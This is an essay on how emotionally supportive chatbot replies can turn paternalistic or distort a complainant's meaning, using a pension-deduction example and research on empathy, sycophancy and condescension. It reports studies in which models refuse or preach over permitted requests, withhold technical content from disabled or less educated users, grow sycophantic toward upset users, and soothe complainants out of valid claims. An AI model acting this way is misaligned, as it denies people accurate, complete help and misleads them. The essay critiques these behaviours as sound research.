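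In practice, it can be hard to say who made the mistake. The deduction from the writer's pension happened before she contacted the chatbot, so a remark about it should count as sympathy for a bad experience. But if an automated phone system took her four calls, she may see the chatbot as the same system failing for a fifth time, since few customers know or care which part of an organisation's software they dealt with. An assistant replying to her should mention the four calls as something that happened to her, then give her better help than she got from them.

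### Was the problem solved?

A chatbot can improve someone's mood without solving their problem, and researchers will miss this if they ask only about mood or satisfaction. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), participants imagined a service problem, rated their mood on a 20-item scale, and talked to one of two randomly assigned chatbots. Afterwards they rated their mood again and reported whether the chatbot had resolved their problem. If mood improves more with one chatbot but the problems remain, the researchers can attribute the extra improvement to that chatbot's manner.

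Many automated systems have more basic problems than their manner. Septianto cites a survey of 1,031 Australians in which 78 percent had used automated customer service but only 39 percent were satisfied with it. The survey does not separate dissatisfaction caused by coldness from dissatisfaction caused by unanswered questions. AVA's developers removed a few condolences without much apparent trouble, but the project took more than 15 months instead of the planned three, largely because they needed AVA to give correct answers.

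A loss of perceived competence also matters more when a wrong answer could do more harm. A shopper who thinks a chatbot is incompetent can ask again tomorrow, but someone dealing with an estate may have a court deadline. Stacey Marz, the Alaska courts' administrative director, warned that acting on incomplete information could seriously harm a family. If "I share your frustration" makes people trust a correct answer less, they may ignore advice they need. A warm manner could also make a wrong answer more convincing, which would look like a success in an experiment that measured only satisfaction.

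### How much emotion, and in what form?

In three experiments with written scenarios, Wu and Li found that satisfaction rose with the intensity of a chatbot's positive emotion up to a point and then fell (*AI-chatbots’ positive emotional expression may backfire*). Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied emotional intensity when a chatbot is trying to recover from a failure. The title of their paper, *The golden zone of AI’s emotional expression in frontline chatbot service failures*, suggests an ideal range there too.

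Designers can't simply copy a level of emotional expression from these results. Wu and Li's curve is for positive emotion, and it may be best to show no cheerfulness to someone whose pension is £340 short. Even a milder version of "I'm delighted to help you with that!" would be a strange reply to the pension message.

The situation also affects how much emotion people want from a chatbot. When researchers asked 51 people to compare replies with no emotion, moderate emotion or deep emotion in twelve everyday scenarios, people often valued the deeply emotional replies but preferred moderate ones in certain scenarios. In interviews, they welcomed support but worried about authenticity, dependency and fairness. A chatbot that uses the same level of warmth in every reply would therefore not suit every situation.

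Whether a chatbot uses text or speech also affects people's feelings, even before it acknowledges them. In another study Septianto describes, people who had experienced a service problem used either a text chatbot or a voicebot. In some situations they responded better to the text chatbot. They also felt more relief, and those who felt more relief rated the service higher. Septianto suggests that typing gives people time to cool down because it is slower and more deliberate than talking.

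This is compatible with *No Hard Feelings*, which compared an empathic voice with an unempathic one and did not test text. An upset customer might do best with text but still prefer a sympathetic voice to a flat one if speech is the only option. If Septianto's explanation is right, someone who has typed out a complaint has already had some time to cool down, so a chatbot has less reason to add soothing words.

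Moving every upset caller to text would be a mistake, though. Some people can't type easily, and others need to talk. Septianto also cites an industry report in which 27 percent of people preferred the phone and 12 percent preferred webchat when told their issue would be resolved.

### Rating empathy and choosing it

People can rate an empathic reply from AI highly and still not want one. *Q&A* describes research in which participants rated AI-written responses as better and more empathetic than human-written ones, and felt more heard, cared for and validated by them. But when participants could choose between empathy from AI and from a human, they tended to choose the human, even though the human's responses were of lower quality. Joshua Wenger and C. Daryl Cameron, two of the researchers, call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

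In one of the studies, AI responses usually got higher ratings than even those written by trained crisis responders, so better writing can't explain the preference for humans.

Effort might explain this, since the psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy matters partly because it takes effort. A friend who listens for an hour shows that you are worth the time, and an AI gives up nothing comparable. Wenger and Cameron's team tested part of this by asking participants how much effort seemed to have gone into each response. Participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, which is not what you would expect from Perry's argument. Wenger points out that they may have answered as if the AI were a person, so it is unclear what they meant by effort.

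The link between apparent effort and empathy was also stronger for human writers, which is partly consistent with Perry's view. When their responses seemed to have taken a lot of effort, they came close to matching the AI.

People who want empathy often want it from somebody they know, as Cameron says, even if that person isn't very good at it. A pension office can't offer that connection through either staff or software, because its clerks are strangers too. But a clerk is answerable for the reply and may have the authority to fix the problem. The experiments on empathy didn't measure how much that matters to a person with a complaint.

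The paradox also affects how we should read the other studies. Someone rating a sympathetic reply to another person's problem can judge how well it is written, but doesn't have to wait for the money. In *Who's Sorry Now*, people evaluated responses to errors the researchers had chosen, and Wu and Li's participants read scenarios. The Alaska testers were closer to the situation, since some may have been grieving, and they asked for fewer condolences. But people in the workplace study were describing their own anger and benefited from acknowledgment, so being personally affected doesn't always make people want less of it. It seems to matter more whether they came for help with the feeling or with something else.

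Some people do choose empathy from AI, and Cameron warns against dismissing what they say they value. Wenger adds that the experiments had people choose between a human and an AI, when often no human is available. At eleven at night, a pensioner may have only the chatbot, but it can still tell her when a person will be available and start looking for the deduction in the meantime.

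## When does emotional support become paternalism?

A user might like a chatbot's sympathetic reply and still be worse off if the sympathy replaced an answer. Philosophers discuss this kind of unrequested help as paternalism. They write mostly about governments and doctors, but their distinctions apply fairly well to chatbots.

### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard definition. An act or omission is paternalistic when it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good.

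Interference is the hardest condition to define. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case, along with withholding information a person has a right to. He does not count a warning label on a cigarette packet, because the smoker can read it and smoke anyway. He also points out that people may neither consent nor refuse because they don't know what somebody is doing to them, so an assistant can't treat a user's silence as permission.

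The condition about motive is hard to apply to software, since a chatbot probably doesn't believe anything about a user's good. But the operator has reasons for its instructions. If a pension office tells its chatbot to soothe angry people to spare them distress, that may be paternalism. If the office wants to shorten conversations or discourage complaints, it isn't paternalism, and it is harder to defend, because the office is managing people's feelings for its own benefit. If the model picked up the behaviour in training and nobody chose it, we can only judge its effect on the user.

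Dworkin explains soft and hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and you can't warn him because you don't speak his language. A soft paternalist would allow you to stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, you have to let him. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

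Suppose the woman who wrote to the pension office had added, "Stop my pension, I don't want another penny from you." An assistant could tell her that this would end next month's payment too, and ask whether she wants to go ahead. That would be soft paternalism, and few people would mind it. Refusing because it thinks she is too upset to decide would be hard paternalism. Anger alone doesn't show that she has misunderstood anything, and Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule an adult of sound mind.

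### Can words alone be paternalistic?

A chatbot can't physically restrain anyone, and it affects people mostly through words. Whether those words interfere with a person's autonomy depends on their effect.

"Please try to calm down" is condescending, but it probably doesn't meet Dworkin's definition of paternalism, because the pension writer can ignore it. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if the speaker distrusts the person's ability to manage their own affairs, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. "Calm down" can do all of this without offering a reason. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. Both accounts would object to "calm down" here,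 since her anger is her own business and she wrote about something else.

An unneeded referral to counselling costs her very little if it comes after the answer. She might even be glad of it. If it comes instead of the answer, she has to contact the office yet again to find out about her money. (A message with a distress signal is different, because a referral may then be the most useful part of the reply.)

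Withholding the answer until she is calmer meets all three conditions. The chatbot might find the deduction and write, "I can see how upset you are, so let's go through the payment when you feel ready." She has a right to information about her own pension, she hasn't agreed to wait, and the delay is for her benefit. But she can at least see what is happening, so she can reply that she is ready now or ask to speak to a person.

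She can't do that if the assistant softens the information without telling her. Suppose the office was recovering an overpayment and she has a month to appeal. To spare her more bad news while she is grieving, the assistant writes that deductions can happen for various reasons and that this must be a very hard time. Both statements are true, but she doesn't learn that the office has made a decision or that she can challenge it.

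Michael Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) that paternalistic acts are worse the more they replace a person's own reasoning. He divides that reasoning into three powers: recognising an option as worth considering, choosing between options, and carrying out the choice. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina wants to stop Ursula enrolling at a college called Middling. Ursula has some reason to resent Tina for making it harder to enrol, more if Tina makes Middling look unattractive, and most if Tina keeps her from seriously considering it.

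By this standard, "calm down" takes the least from the pension writer, and the unneeded referral takes slightly more if it comes after the answer. Making her wait takes more than either, because it obstructs something she has already decided to do. Softening the reply by leaving out the appeal takes the most, because she can't consider an option she doesn't know about. This order can change. Softening only the tone ("I'm sorry, but the deduction was correct") takes nothing from her, and an open delay could be the worst of the four if the appeal deadline were tomorrow.

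Language models soften what they tell people who seem upset. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models first judged each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then replied to it as a message from the user. When they addressed the narrator directly, the models dropped between 28 and 46 percent of their judgments that the narrator was in the wrong.

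Adding a line saying that the user had recently been feeling lonely raised the rate by another 12.9 percentage points on average, and a line about distress raised it by 10.3. One post came from a juror who had hidden that they knew the defendant. A model called this highly unethical, but when told that the user had been sad lately, it remarked that the juror had managed to keep their cool.

Joy also raised the rate, by 7.8 points, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning any emotion at all. These were also moral opinions, about which some tact is reasonable, while an appeal deadline is a fact. But in a second part of the study, on unpopular opinions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, became 57.9 points more likely to take no position instead of disagreeing when told that the user was distressed. This is closer to the vague reply about deductions. Li and colleagues point out that such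 replies can look balanced or thoughtful, which makes them harder to notice than flattery.

### "You're not broken"

Complaints about this sort of manner led OpenAI to replace GPT-5.2 Instant, the most-used model in ChatGPT, in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, introduced the new model. Users had told the company that the old one sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. OpenAI also admitted that its tone could feel "cringe" or overbearing, and that it could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The new model was meant to use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

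The announcement includes both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's gender ratio, working hours and dating apps, and later assured the user that none of this made them unlovable. But the user hadn't mentioned feeling broken or unlovable. Reassuring people that they aren't broken implies that they were wondering whether they are, and might well make someone worry about it who hadn't before.

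According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Instant "jumps straight into the answer" without that statement. The response does omit it, but still opens with the reassurance that many smart and attractive people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. It later includes "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure." The reassurance is less blunt, but it still answers a worry the user never expressed.

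The new answer also makes claims about the user that the old one didn't. It mentions that they are about to move to New York and lists what they tend to want from a relationship, including authenticity and depth, "based on how you talk about relationships". The eight-word question contains none of this, so the model was presumably using earlier conversations. The user may have mentioned the move in those conversations, but the list of what they want is an interpretation, and they can't see what it is based on.

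Neither answer was paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because both went on to give the advice. In another example from the announcement, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with a long explanation of what it couldn't do, and declined to help with hitting a real target. This wasn't paternalistic either, though it was closer because the model withheld something the user wanted. Its stated reason was that such calculations make a weapon more effective, which is mainly a concern for other people. A reply can be preachy without being paternalistic, and a model may still withhold things for the user's own good after its developer removes the preaching.

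### The case against empathetic AI

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that conversational AI should not try to regulate people's emotions at all.

They start by claiming that an AI system's empathy has no real basis, because empathy requires understanding and sharing another person's emotion, and they believe no AI system can do either. In their view, its sympathy is only a performance, which gives people a false sense that their feelings are valid or important.

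The next premise in the argument is that a system will make mistakes about emotion. It has to identify the emotion correctly and then decide whether it is appropriate. The second task is harder. Fear does not fit a situation without danger. It can also fit the situation but rest on bad reasons, as when someone fears tsunamis because they think tsunamis cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman is both fitting and reasonable, but showing it could get you killed. A friend also considers your character, and might encourage your anger if you have trouble standing up for yourself. To do the same, a chatbot would have to know your character and have a view about what it should be.

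The third premise is that designers have tended to build systems that amplify pleasant emotions and soothe painful ones, although painful emotions are useful. Grief can show you, and the people around you, how much you valued what you lost. Anger signals that you see an injustice and moves you to act. In the paper's example, a boss denies someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, and your anger leads you to write a letter of complaint. Curry and Cercas Curry say that people should be free of negative emotions because they have nothing to be upset about, "not because we have devised an emotional pacifier". They worry that such systems would push users and society towards a narrow idea of happiness as the absence of negative emotion.

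A person who wrongly talks a friend out of being angry is morally responsible for the consequences, but it is unclear who is responsible when a chatbot does the same.

Whether the anger in the pension message is justified depends on whether the office did something wrong, and nobody can know that before looking at the writer's account. An assistant that soothes her first treats her anger as a problem before finding out whether it is justified. Her anger is probably also part of why she wrote after four failed calls.

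The worry about misreading emotion is weaker here, because she says she is furious. Models have also become better at detecting emotion since 2022, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. A human clerk can misjudge a caller's feelings too. Curry and Cercas Curry anticipate this reply in a footnote to their first version, where they say that something isn't permissible for one party just because another does it. That is true, but an operator choosing between a chatbot and a clerk still needs to know which makes more mistakes.

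An assistant's lack of shared feeling is a reason not to say "I share your frustration", but it isn't a reason to avoid "You've rung four times about this £340", which doesn't claim any feeling. The argument is therefore much stronger against soothing than against acknowledgment. Validation falls somewhere between the two, because saying "Anyone would be furious" means judging that the emotion fits the situation.

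Gueorguieva and colleagues found some evidence that models don't weigh each case the way a friend would. A single template matched between 83 and 90 percent of the models' empathic replies, and between 60 and 83 percent in a second set. If models use the same sequence of moves for most problems, their replies seem unlikely to depend much on whether each person's emotion is justified. The researchers caution that the replies still vary with context, and that people like them.

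The most serious difficulty for Curry and Cercas Curry is that people seek out this kind of support. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about talking to chatbots. People valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and for not making them feel like a burden. Taking this support away from adults who have chosen it, for their own good, would itself look rather paternalistic.

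Huang and colleagues also describe tensions over dependency and the validation of delusions, and they note that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users. The fact that users want support also doesn't show that it is harmless, so the reply doesn't refute the worry about soothing. Someone whose justified anger fades may feel better and never send the letter of complaint, and would probably report being satisfied.

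Consent affects whether emotional support is paternalistic. Someone who opens a chat to talk about being lonely has asked for support, whereas the pension writer asked for £340. Curry and Cercas Curry themselves accept that validation may help in psychotherapy or educational chatbots.

### Talking down to particular groups

A clerk who hears that a caller is eighty or blind may start to speak more slowly and explain less. Language models seem to do something similar.

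Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, put 500 questions from ten fields to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered every question once on its own and again after various disclosures of a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." This produced 65,000 pairs of answers.

In one pair, the user asked how to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Without a disclosure, the model gave the derivation. When the user had first asked about setting up a screen reader, the model gave no equations, compared options to an insurance policy, and offered to go through the mathematics. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so blindness was no reason to leave them out.

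On an index of lost technical content that runs from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.34, with physics the worst affected and medicine the least. That score is hard to interpret because the index ignores gains, and because each model answered only once per condition, so two answers given without any disclosure would also differ and score above zero. Other results are more convincing. The reading level, which could have risen or fallen, fell by almost a school grade, and human raters preferred the answer given without a disclosure in 82 percent of comparisons. The researchers tested commercial models only on prompts that had already produced large effects, so the study can't show how often those models show these effects.

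Older research found similar treatment of other groups. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reported that models gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English. Claude, Anthropic's model, withheld information from less educated users more often, and its refusals were often condescending. Developers have since replaced those models, but *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which disabled people described models' explanations of prejudice against them as "cold, calculated, and condescending".

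The evidence on older people is less direct. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 short stories that three models wrote about everyday matters such as online banking. Younger characters often helped the older ones and sometimes made decisions for them, and the stories treated older people's achievements as remarkable for their age. A model that writes such stories might still answer older users properly. However, the paper cites an earlier finding that language models and people show about the same level of benevolent ageism, which is warmth combined with an assumption that older people are less capable.

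Upadhyay and colleagues call the result for disabled users an "inclusion tax". These users have to ask again for the full answer, hide their disability, or make do with less. The pension writer can't hide her situation, because the office knows she draws a pension and she had to mention the funeral to explain the problem with the timing. If an assistant simplifies its answers for elderly widows, she will get the simplified answer. The paper's remedy is to adapt the format to a disability without changing the content. For a pension office, that could mean sending the same decision in large print, with the appeal deadline still in it.

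### Four questions to ask of a reply

An operator can check a draft reply by asking four questions. Did the user ask for emotional support? Does the reply assume feelings they didn't express? Does it delay or replace the help they asked for? Can they decline the emotional support? The table applies these questions to possible replies to the pension message.

| Reply | Did she ask for it? | Does it presume a state she didn't express? | Does it delay or replace help? | Can she decline it? |
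|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please try to calm down." | No | Yes, that she has lost control | Barely | Yes, by ignoring it |
| A counselling link after the answer | No | Possibly, that she isn't coping | No | Yes |
| "Let's go through the payment when you feel ready." | No | Yes, that she isn't ready | Yes | Yes, but she has to argue |
| A decision with the appeal deadline left out to spare her | No | Yes, that she can't take bad news | Yes | No, because she doesn't know |
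| "You've rung four times about this £340. Which month's payment was it?" | No | No | No | Yes |

She didn't ask for any of these remarks, including the good one, so being unrequested isn't a fault in itself. But an unrequested remark has to do well on the other questions. If she had asked for comfort, the assistant could reasonably spend longer on her feelings and risk a guess about them. The most serious failing is leaving a user unable to decline, and a user in that position usually doesn't know what is happening. Customers who experience reactance at least know that something has annoyed them.

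An assistant can pass the test without doing whatever the user says. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that in emotionally sensitive conversations, overriding what people ask for undermines their autonomy and leads them to work around the system, while complying uncritically abandons a duty of care. It says developers have mostly treated this as a choice between safety and autonomy and have worked out few options in between. One such option is to ask the writer whether she really wants to stop her pension. This delays her request by one message, and she can still go ahead by answering "yes".

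## How can a supportive reply distort what the user meant?

Every reply to a complaint implies an interpretation of it. Suppose a woman writes to a pension office's assistant that the office took £340 from her and that she wants it back. If the assistant answers "I'm sorry you're going through such a difficult time", it treats her message as being about a difficult time. The reply is kind and contains nothing false, but it distorts her message because it leaves out her claim.

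A supportive reply can distort what the user meant in the conversation itself, before anyone summarises the message or passes it on. The distortion does harm even if the user isn't offended, because the assistant's reading of the message affects what it does next.

### Answering the feeling instead of the claim

Suppose the assistant writes, "It's completely understandable to feel this way after losing your husband. Please be gentle with yourself." This responds only to "I'm furious", not to "I want it back". It also attributes her fury to her husband's death, when she had attributed it to the deduction.

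Some service assistants make nearly the opposite mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, shops and similar businesses. They based the 2,500 scenarios on real complaints posted on X. Each customer knew the whole story but revealed it gradually, depending on what the assistant said. Another model scored the conversations. All seven assistants did better at providing a suitable remedy than at treating the customer well or running a fair process.

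They also often offered compensation before understanding the complaint, and did much better when the researchers gave them the customer's full story at the start. So they were weakest at finding out what had happened. An early offer of money can miss the claim as completely as sympathy does. After reading "We'd like to offer you £25 as a gesture of goodwill", the pension writer still wouldn't know whether the office should have taken £340.

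### Giving the anger another name or another cause

Language models have tended to label emotions as sadness when people report something else. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six models 5,250 short descriptions of emotional events, written by students in 15 countries. The models chose each emotion from a list of seven, and commonly labelled anger, disgust and shame as sadness. One model, Mistral, hardly ever recognised anger, while GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek did better on it. Newer models have since replaced these, and the pension writer makes the task easier by naming her emotion. Without "I'm furious", though, a model could easily have guessed sadness because she mentions the funeral.

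A user who is angry about losing £340 is accusing somebody. If the assistant replies, "I'm sorry you're feeling so sad", it ignores the accusation and responds as if the user were sad and might want comfort.

Replacing the user's word with a vaguer one has a similar effect. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) reports what mental health professionals thought of a chatbot that helps people examine unhelpful thoughts. One user said they felt "embarrassed", and the chatbot summarised the experience as "tough". Changing "furious" to "upset" would lose meaning in the same way. People seem to care about such differences of degree. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had an AI answer questions as each of their 20 participants. The participants accepted its answers most readily when the wording was as strong as their own would have been.

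A reply can also recognise the user's emotion but attribute it to a cause the user never mentioned. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm disabled" to the start of 1,307 social media posts by people who were suicidal or otherwise distressed. None of the original posts mentioned the writer's identity. They then compared six models' replies to the posts with and without the added sentence. When the added identity was a marginalised one, several models more often attributed the distress to hardships they associated with that identity, although nothing in the posts supported this. The replies were often otherwise sympathetic, and overall the models recognised suicide risk about as well as they did without the added sentence.

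Goel and colleagues didn't test widowhood, but an assistant could easily make the same mistake with the pension message. Replying "Grief can make money worries feel much bigger" would suggest that the writer is angry because of the funeral, when she mentioned the funeral as part of what the office did to her.

### Taking her side without checking

An assistant that wants to respect a user's anger can overstate her claim. Suppose she is angry that an office took money from her. The reply "You're right, they should never have taken it" keeps the force of her message but treats her allegation as fact. If a drafting assistant says this, she may go into a dispute expecting to win when the office was only recovering an overpayment.

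Chi and colleagues, who showed that comforting people and agreeing with them are nearly independent, ran three studies of this behaviour. In the first, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts, once with no assigned persona, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's therapist. Two other models then checked each reply for nine behaviours and rated how strong each was.

The nine behaviours fell into three statistical groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing included validation, comfort and affirming the person's worth. Reframing included explaining the psychology and disagreeing about who was to blame. Endorsing included treating the person's guesses about motives as fact and intensifying the emotion. Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80 percent of replies and each reframing behaviour in at least 68 percent, while the endorsing behaviours appeared in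 19 to 40 percent.

Both personas made the model more soothing, but they had opposite effects on whether it took the person's side. The table shows the changes relative to using no persona, in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

These shifts are modest, and the researchers didn't test a customer service persona. Still, an operator that tells its assistant to talk like a supportive friend may also make it agree with more accusations. Talking like a therapist isn't obviously better for a pension office's assistant, because it brings more reframing. The assistant has no basis for reinterpreting the deduction until it has looked at the account.

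Replies to venting posts also soothed and endorsed more than replies to requests for advice. In the researchers' larger collection of posts, "you" was among the words most typical of venting. On Reddit, the "you" in an angry post is often someone who will never read it. The pension message also begins with "You", but its writer is addressing the office that took the money. An assistant that treats her message as venting will misjudge what kind of reply she needs.

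The second study tested whether people with clinical training could identify the same behaviours by having two of them independently rate 60 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. It was only 0.40 for endorsing, so even trained readers found it hard to tell when a reply had taken sides. The two models' ratings agreed fairly well with the average of the two people's ratings, at between 0.63 and 0.72.

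In the third study, 94 American adults without such training each read one post and its three replies. They caught only 60 percent of endorsements, a rough figure because it rests on 30 cases. By majority vote, they did somewhat better on reframing (67 percent) and much better on soothing (86 percent). They could often tell which persona had written a reply, but they rated all three about equally helpful, averaging between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. An operator that relied on helpfulness ratings wouldn't discover that a friendly persona had made its assistant more partisan.

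The participants judged replies to other people's problems, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone's feelings or decisions. Their scoring guide does suggest a way to mention a judgment without adopting it. It gives the lowest endorsement score to a reply that presents an interpretation as the other person's, such as "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate." The pension assistant could say, "You think we were wrong to take it."

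### Treating a judgment as a mood

When a user writes that an office handled a deduction wrongly, the reply "I can see you're feeling frustrated about the deduction" treats her claim as a feeling. The feeling can pass without anyone checking whether she is right. One of the professionals who reviewed a chatbot for examining users' thoughts had a related concern that it attributed ordinary emotions, such as anger, to faulty beliefs.

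In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a correct response to the world. Someone disappointed by a betrayal wishes it hadn't happened, while someone angry about it implies that it shouldn't have happened, and may be right or wrong about that. On her account, anger is apt only if there was a moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Anger can be apt whether or not it does any good.

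Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who responds to your anger by warning that it will only lead to more cheating. The lover has wronged you twice, first by cheating and then by refusing to consider whether your anger is justified. People do something similar when they explain anger by its causes, such as a bad character, and stop asking about the reasons for it. Telling the pension writer that "Grief can make everything feel worse" is a gentle way of doing this, because it explains her anger by her grief. Srinivasan also sees anger as communication, because it calls on other people to recognise a wrong. A reply that responds only to the writer's distress ignores the wrong she wants recognised.

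Srinivasan writes mainly about victims of racism and other systematic injustice, who often have to choose between justified anger and their own interests. A disputed deduction is a much smaller matter, and there may have been no injustice. If the office was properly recovering an overpayment but the writer had good reason to think otherwise, Srinivasan would call the writer's anger excusable but not apt.

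Other philosophers think people should avoid anger even when somebody has wronged them. Martha Nussbaum argues that anger involves a wish for payback, which can't undo the harm. She makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, and says angry people should move to it as quickly as they can. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, describes Transition-Anger as closer to compassionate hope. Glen Pettigrove points to psychological research suggesting that anger distorts judgment. Someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat at home, and more likely to believe the cat deserves it. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, argues against Srinivasan that accuracy can't vindicate anger.

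Srinivasan replies to Nussbaum that angry people often want the offender to recognise what they did, which isn't the same as revenge. Pettigrove's point is more relevant to a pension office, since the writer's fury might convince her that the office acted out of malice, or keep her from taking in a letter that explains the overpayment. Her anger could also hurt her case if staff take less care over angry messages.

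Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse. But this is partly because of how other people respond to anger, and those people often include the ones advising calm. If a pension office warns the writer that furious messages get poor results, it is describing its own behaviour, which it could change. The same advice would be more acceptable from a drafting assistant, which works for her and can't control how the office treats angry letters.

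If a user is angry about a £340 deduction and her anger is mistaken, the assistant can tell her why: "We took the £340 because we overpaid you in March." Unlike "Take a breath," this reply treats her anger as a claim that could be wrong and gives her a reason to give it up.

### Steering the next message

A reply can also change the user's account. Suppose the assistant asks, "How have you been coping since the funeral?" A polite person will answer, perhaps by saying that she isn't sleeping. The assistant responds to that, and after a few more messages the conversation is about her loneliness as a widow, and the £340 she mentioned at the start hasn't come up again. A reviewer would find this hard to notice, because the assistant never misquoted her and she supplied every detail herself.

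There is little evidence for this. Ng and colleagues' simulated customers revealed more or less depending on the replies, but the researchers designed them to. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies. The call about the catheter still suggests that replies can change a complaint, since the man began by asking for an earlier test and was hinting at negligence by the end. Asking "Which month's payment was it?" also steers the conversation, but towards something the writer asked about.

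### Cooling the mark out

Institutions steered complainants long before chatbots. The sociologist Erving Goffman began *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) with a confidence trick. A gang persuades a victim, the "mark", to put money into a rigged gamble, then takes the money. Sometimes one of the gang stays behind to console him, so that he accepts the loss and doesn't complain to the police.

Goffman argued that respectable organisations, like gangs of con artists, employ people to pacify those they have let down, including complaint department staff and the restaurant hostess who calms an unhappy diner. An institution has more need than a gang to keep its customers quiet because it can't leave town.

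One way to cool someone out is to listen with apparent sympathy, because a complaint tends to weaken once the person has fully expressed it. Another is to stall, so that the person gets used to the loss before it is certain. A third is to pay some compensation. Someone who refuses to be cooled out can "squawk", meaning make a formal complaint to somebody who has to take notice. Goffman added that the staff who do this protect themselves from guilt by deciding that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". In Srinivasan's terms, they have stopped asking whether the anger is justified.

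Goffman's essay relies on examples, not data, and it is mostly about damaged pride. The mark suffers because he thought he was too shrewd to fall for a trick. Goffman didn't think all consolation was dishonest, since people need help accepting losses that nobody could have prevented.

An assistant cools a complainant out when it reduces her anger while her claim is still open, without moving the claim forward or telling her who can. Suppose she is disputing a £340 pension deduction. If the pension office has checked the deduction, found it correct and heard her appeal, helping her come to terms with the loss would be kind. If she still has a month to appeal, the same words make it more likely that the office keeps money it may owe her. A model that habitually soothes users can have this effect even if its operator doesn't intend it. Goffman thought people who cooled others out found the work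 distasteful because they felt guilty. Software presumably feels no such guilt, and it can keep listening to any number of people until they are less inclined to pursue their complaints.

### Do calming replies cost people money?

Nobody seems to have measured whether calming replies from an AI assistant lead people to drop complaints or recover less money. In the workplace study, an empathetic chatbot reduced people's anger, but they weren't pursuing a claim against the chatbot's operator.

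The closest evidence comes from a firm that sold goods on the German eBay site. In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) studied 632 customers who had given the firm a negative or neutral review. The firm asked all of them to withdraw the review, and the researchers randomly assigned whether the request came with an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. Of those who received an apology, 44.8 percent withdrew the review, compared with 19.3 percent of those offered €2.50 and 22.9 percent of those offered €5. The larger offer was more than a fifth of the average purchase price of €23.20.

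An apology that cost nothing therefore persuaded more people to take back a criticism than an offer of money did. But the apology came with an explanation of what had gone wrong and the offers of money didn't, so the explanation may account for part of the difference. No group received the request without either an apology or an offer of money. The customers also gave up a public review rather than a claim to a refund. People might be less willing to give up £340, although the apology worked about equally well for cheap and expensive purchases.

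Customer ratings can't show whether a supportive reply distorted what the user meant, because they can also reflect the assistant's manner. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, customers gave lower ratings to chats that AI handled without human help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) attributes this to the AI's communication style rather than to how well it resolved problems. A pleasant manner can probably raise ratings even when the assistant doesn't solve the problem.

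An operator could test this by randomly assigning calming or plain replies, then counting formal complaints, successful appeals and money returned. A fall in complaints wouldn't by itself show harm, because a good explanation also reduces complaints. The operator would have to check a sample of the abandoned claims to see how many were valid.

### Replies that keep the whole message

A reply to the pension message can keep its facts, request, judgment, emotion and urgency without being long. Before anyone has looked at the account, the assistant could write:

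> You've rung four times about losing £340 from your pension two weeks after your husband's funeral. You're furious and you want it back. I'll find out why we took it and whether we should have. Which month's payment was it?

With the words "whether we should have", the assistant leaves her judgment as a question for the office to answer, neither agreeing with the accusation nor dropping it. If the assistant can't see her account, it should say so and tell her who will check.

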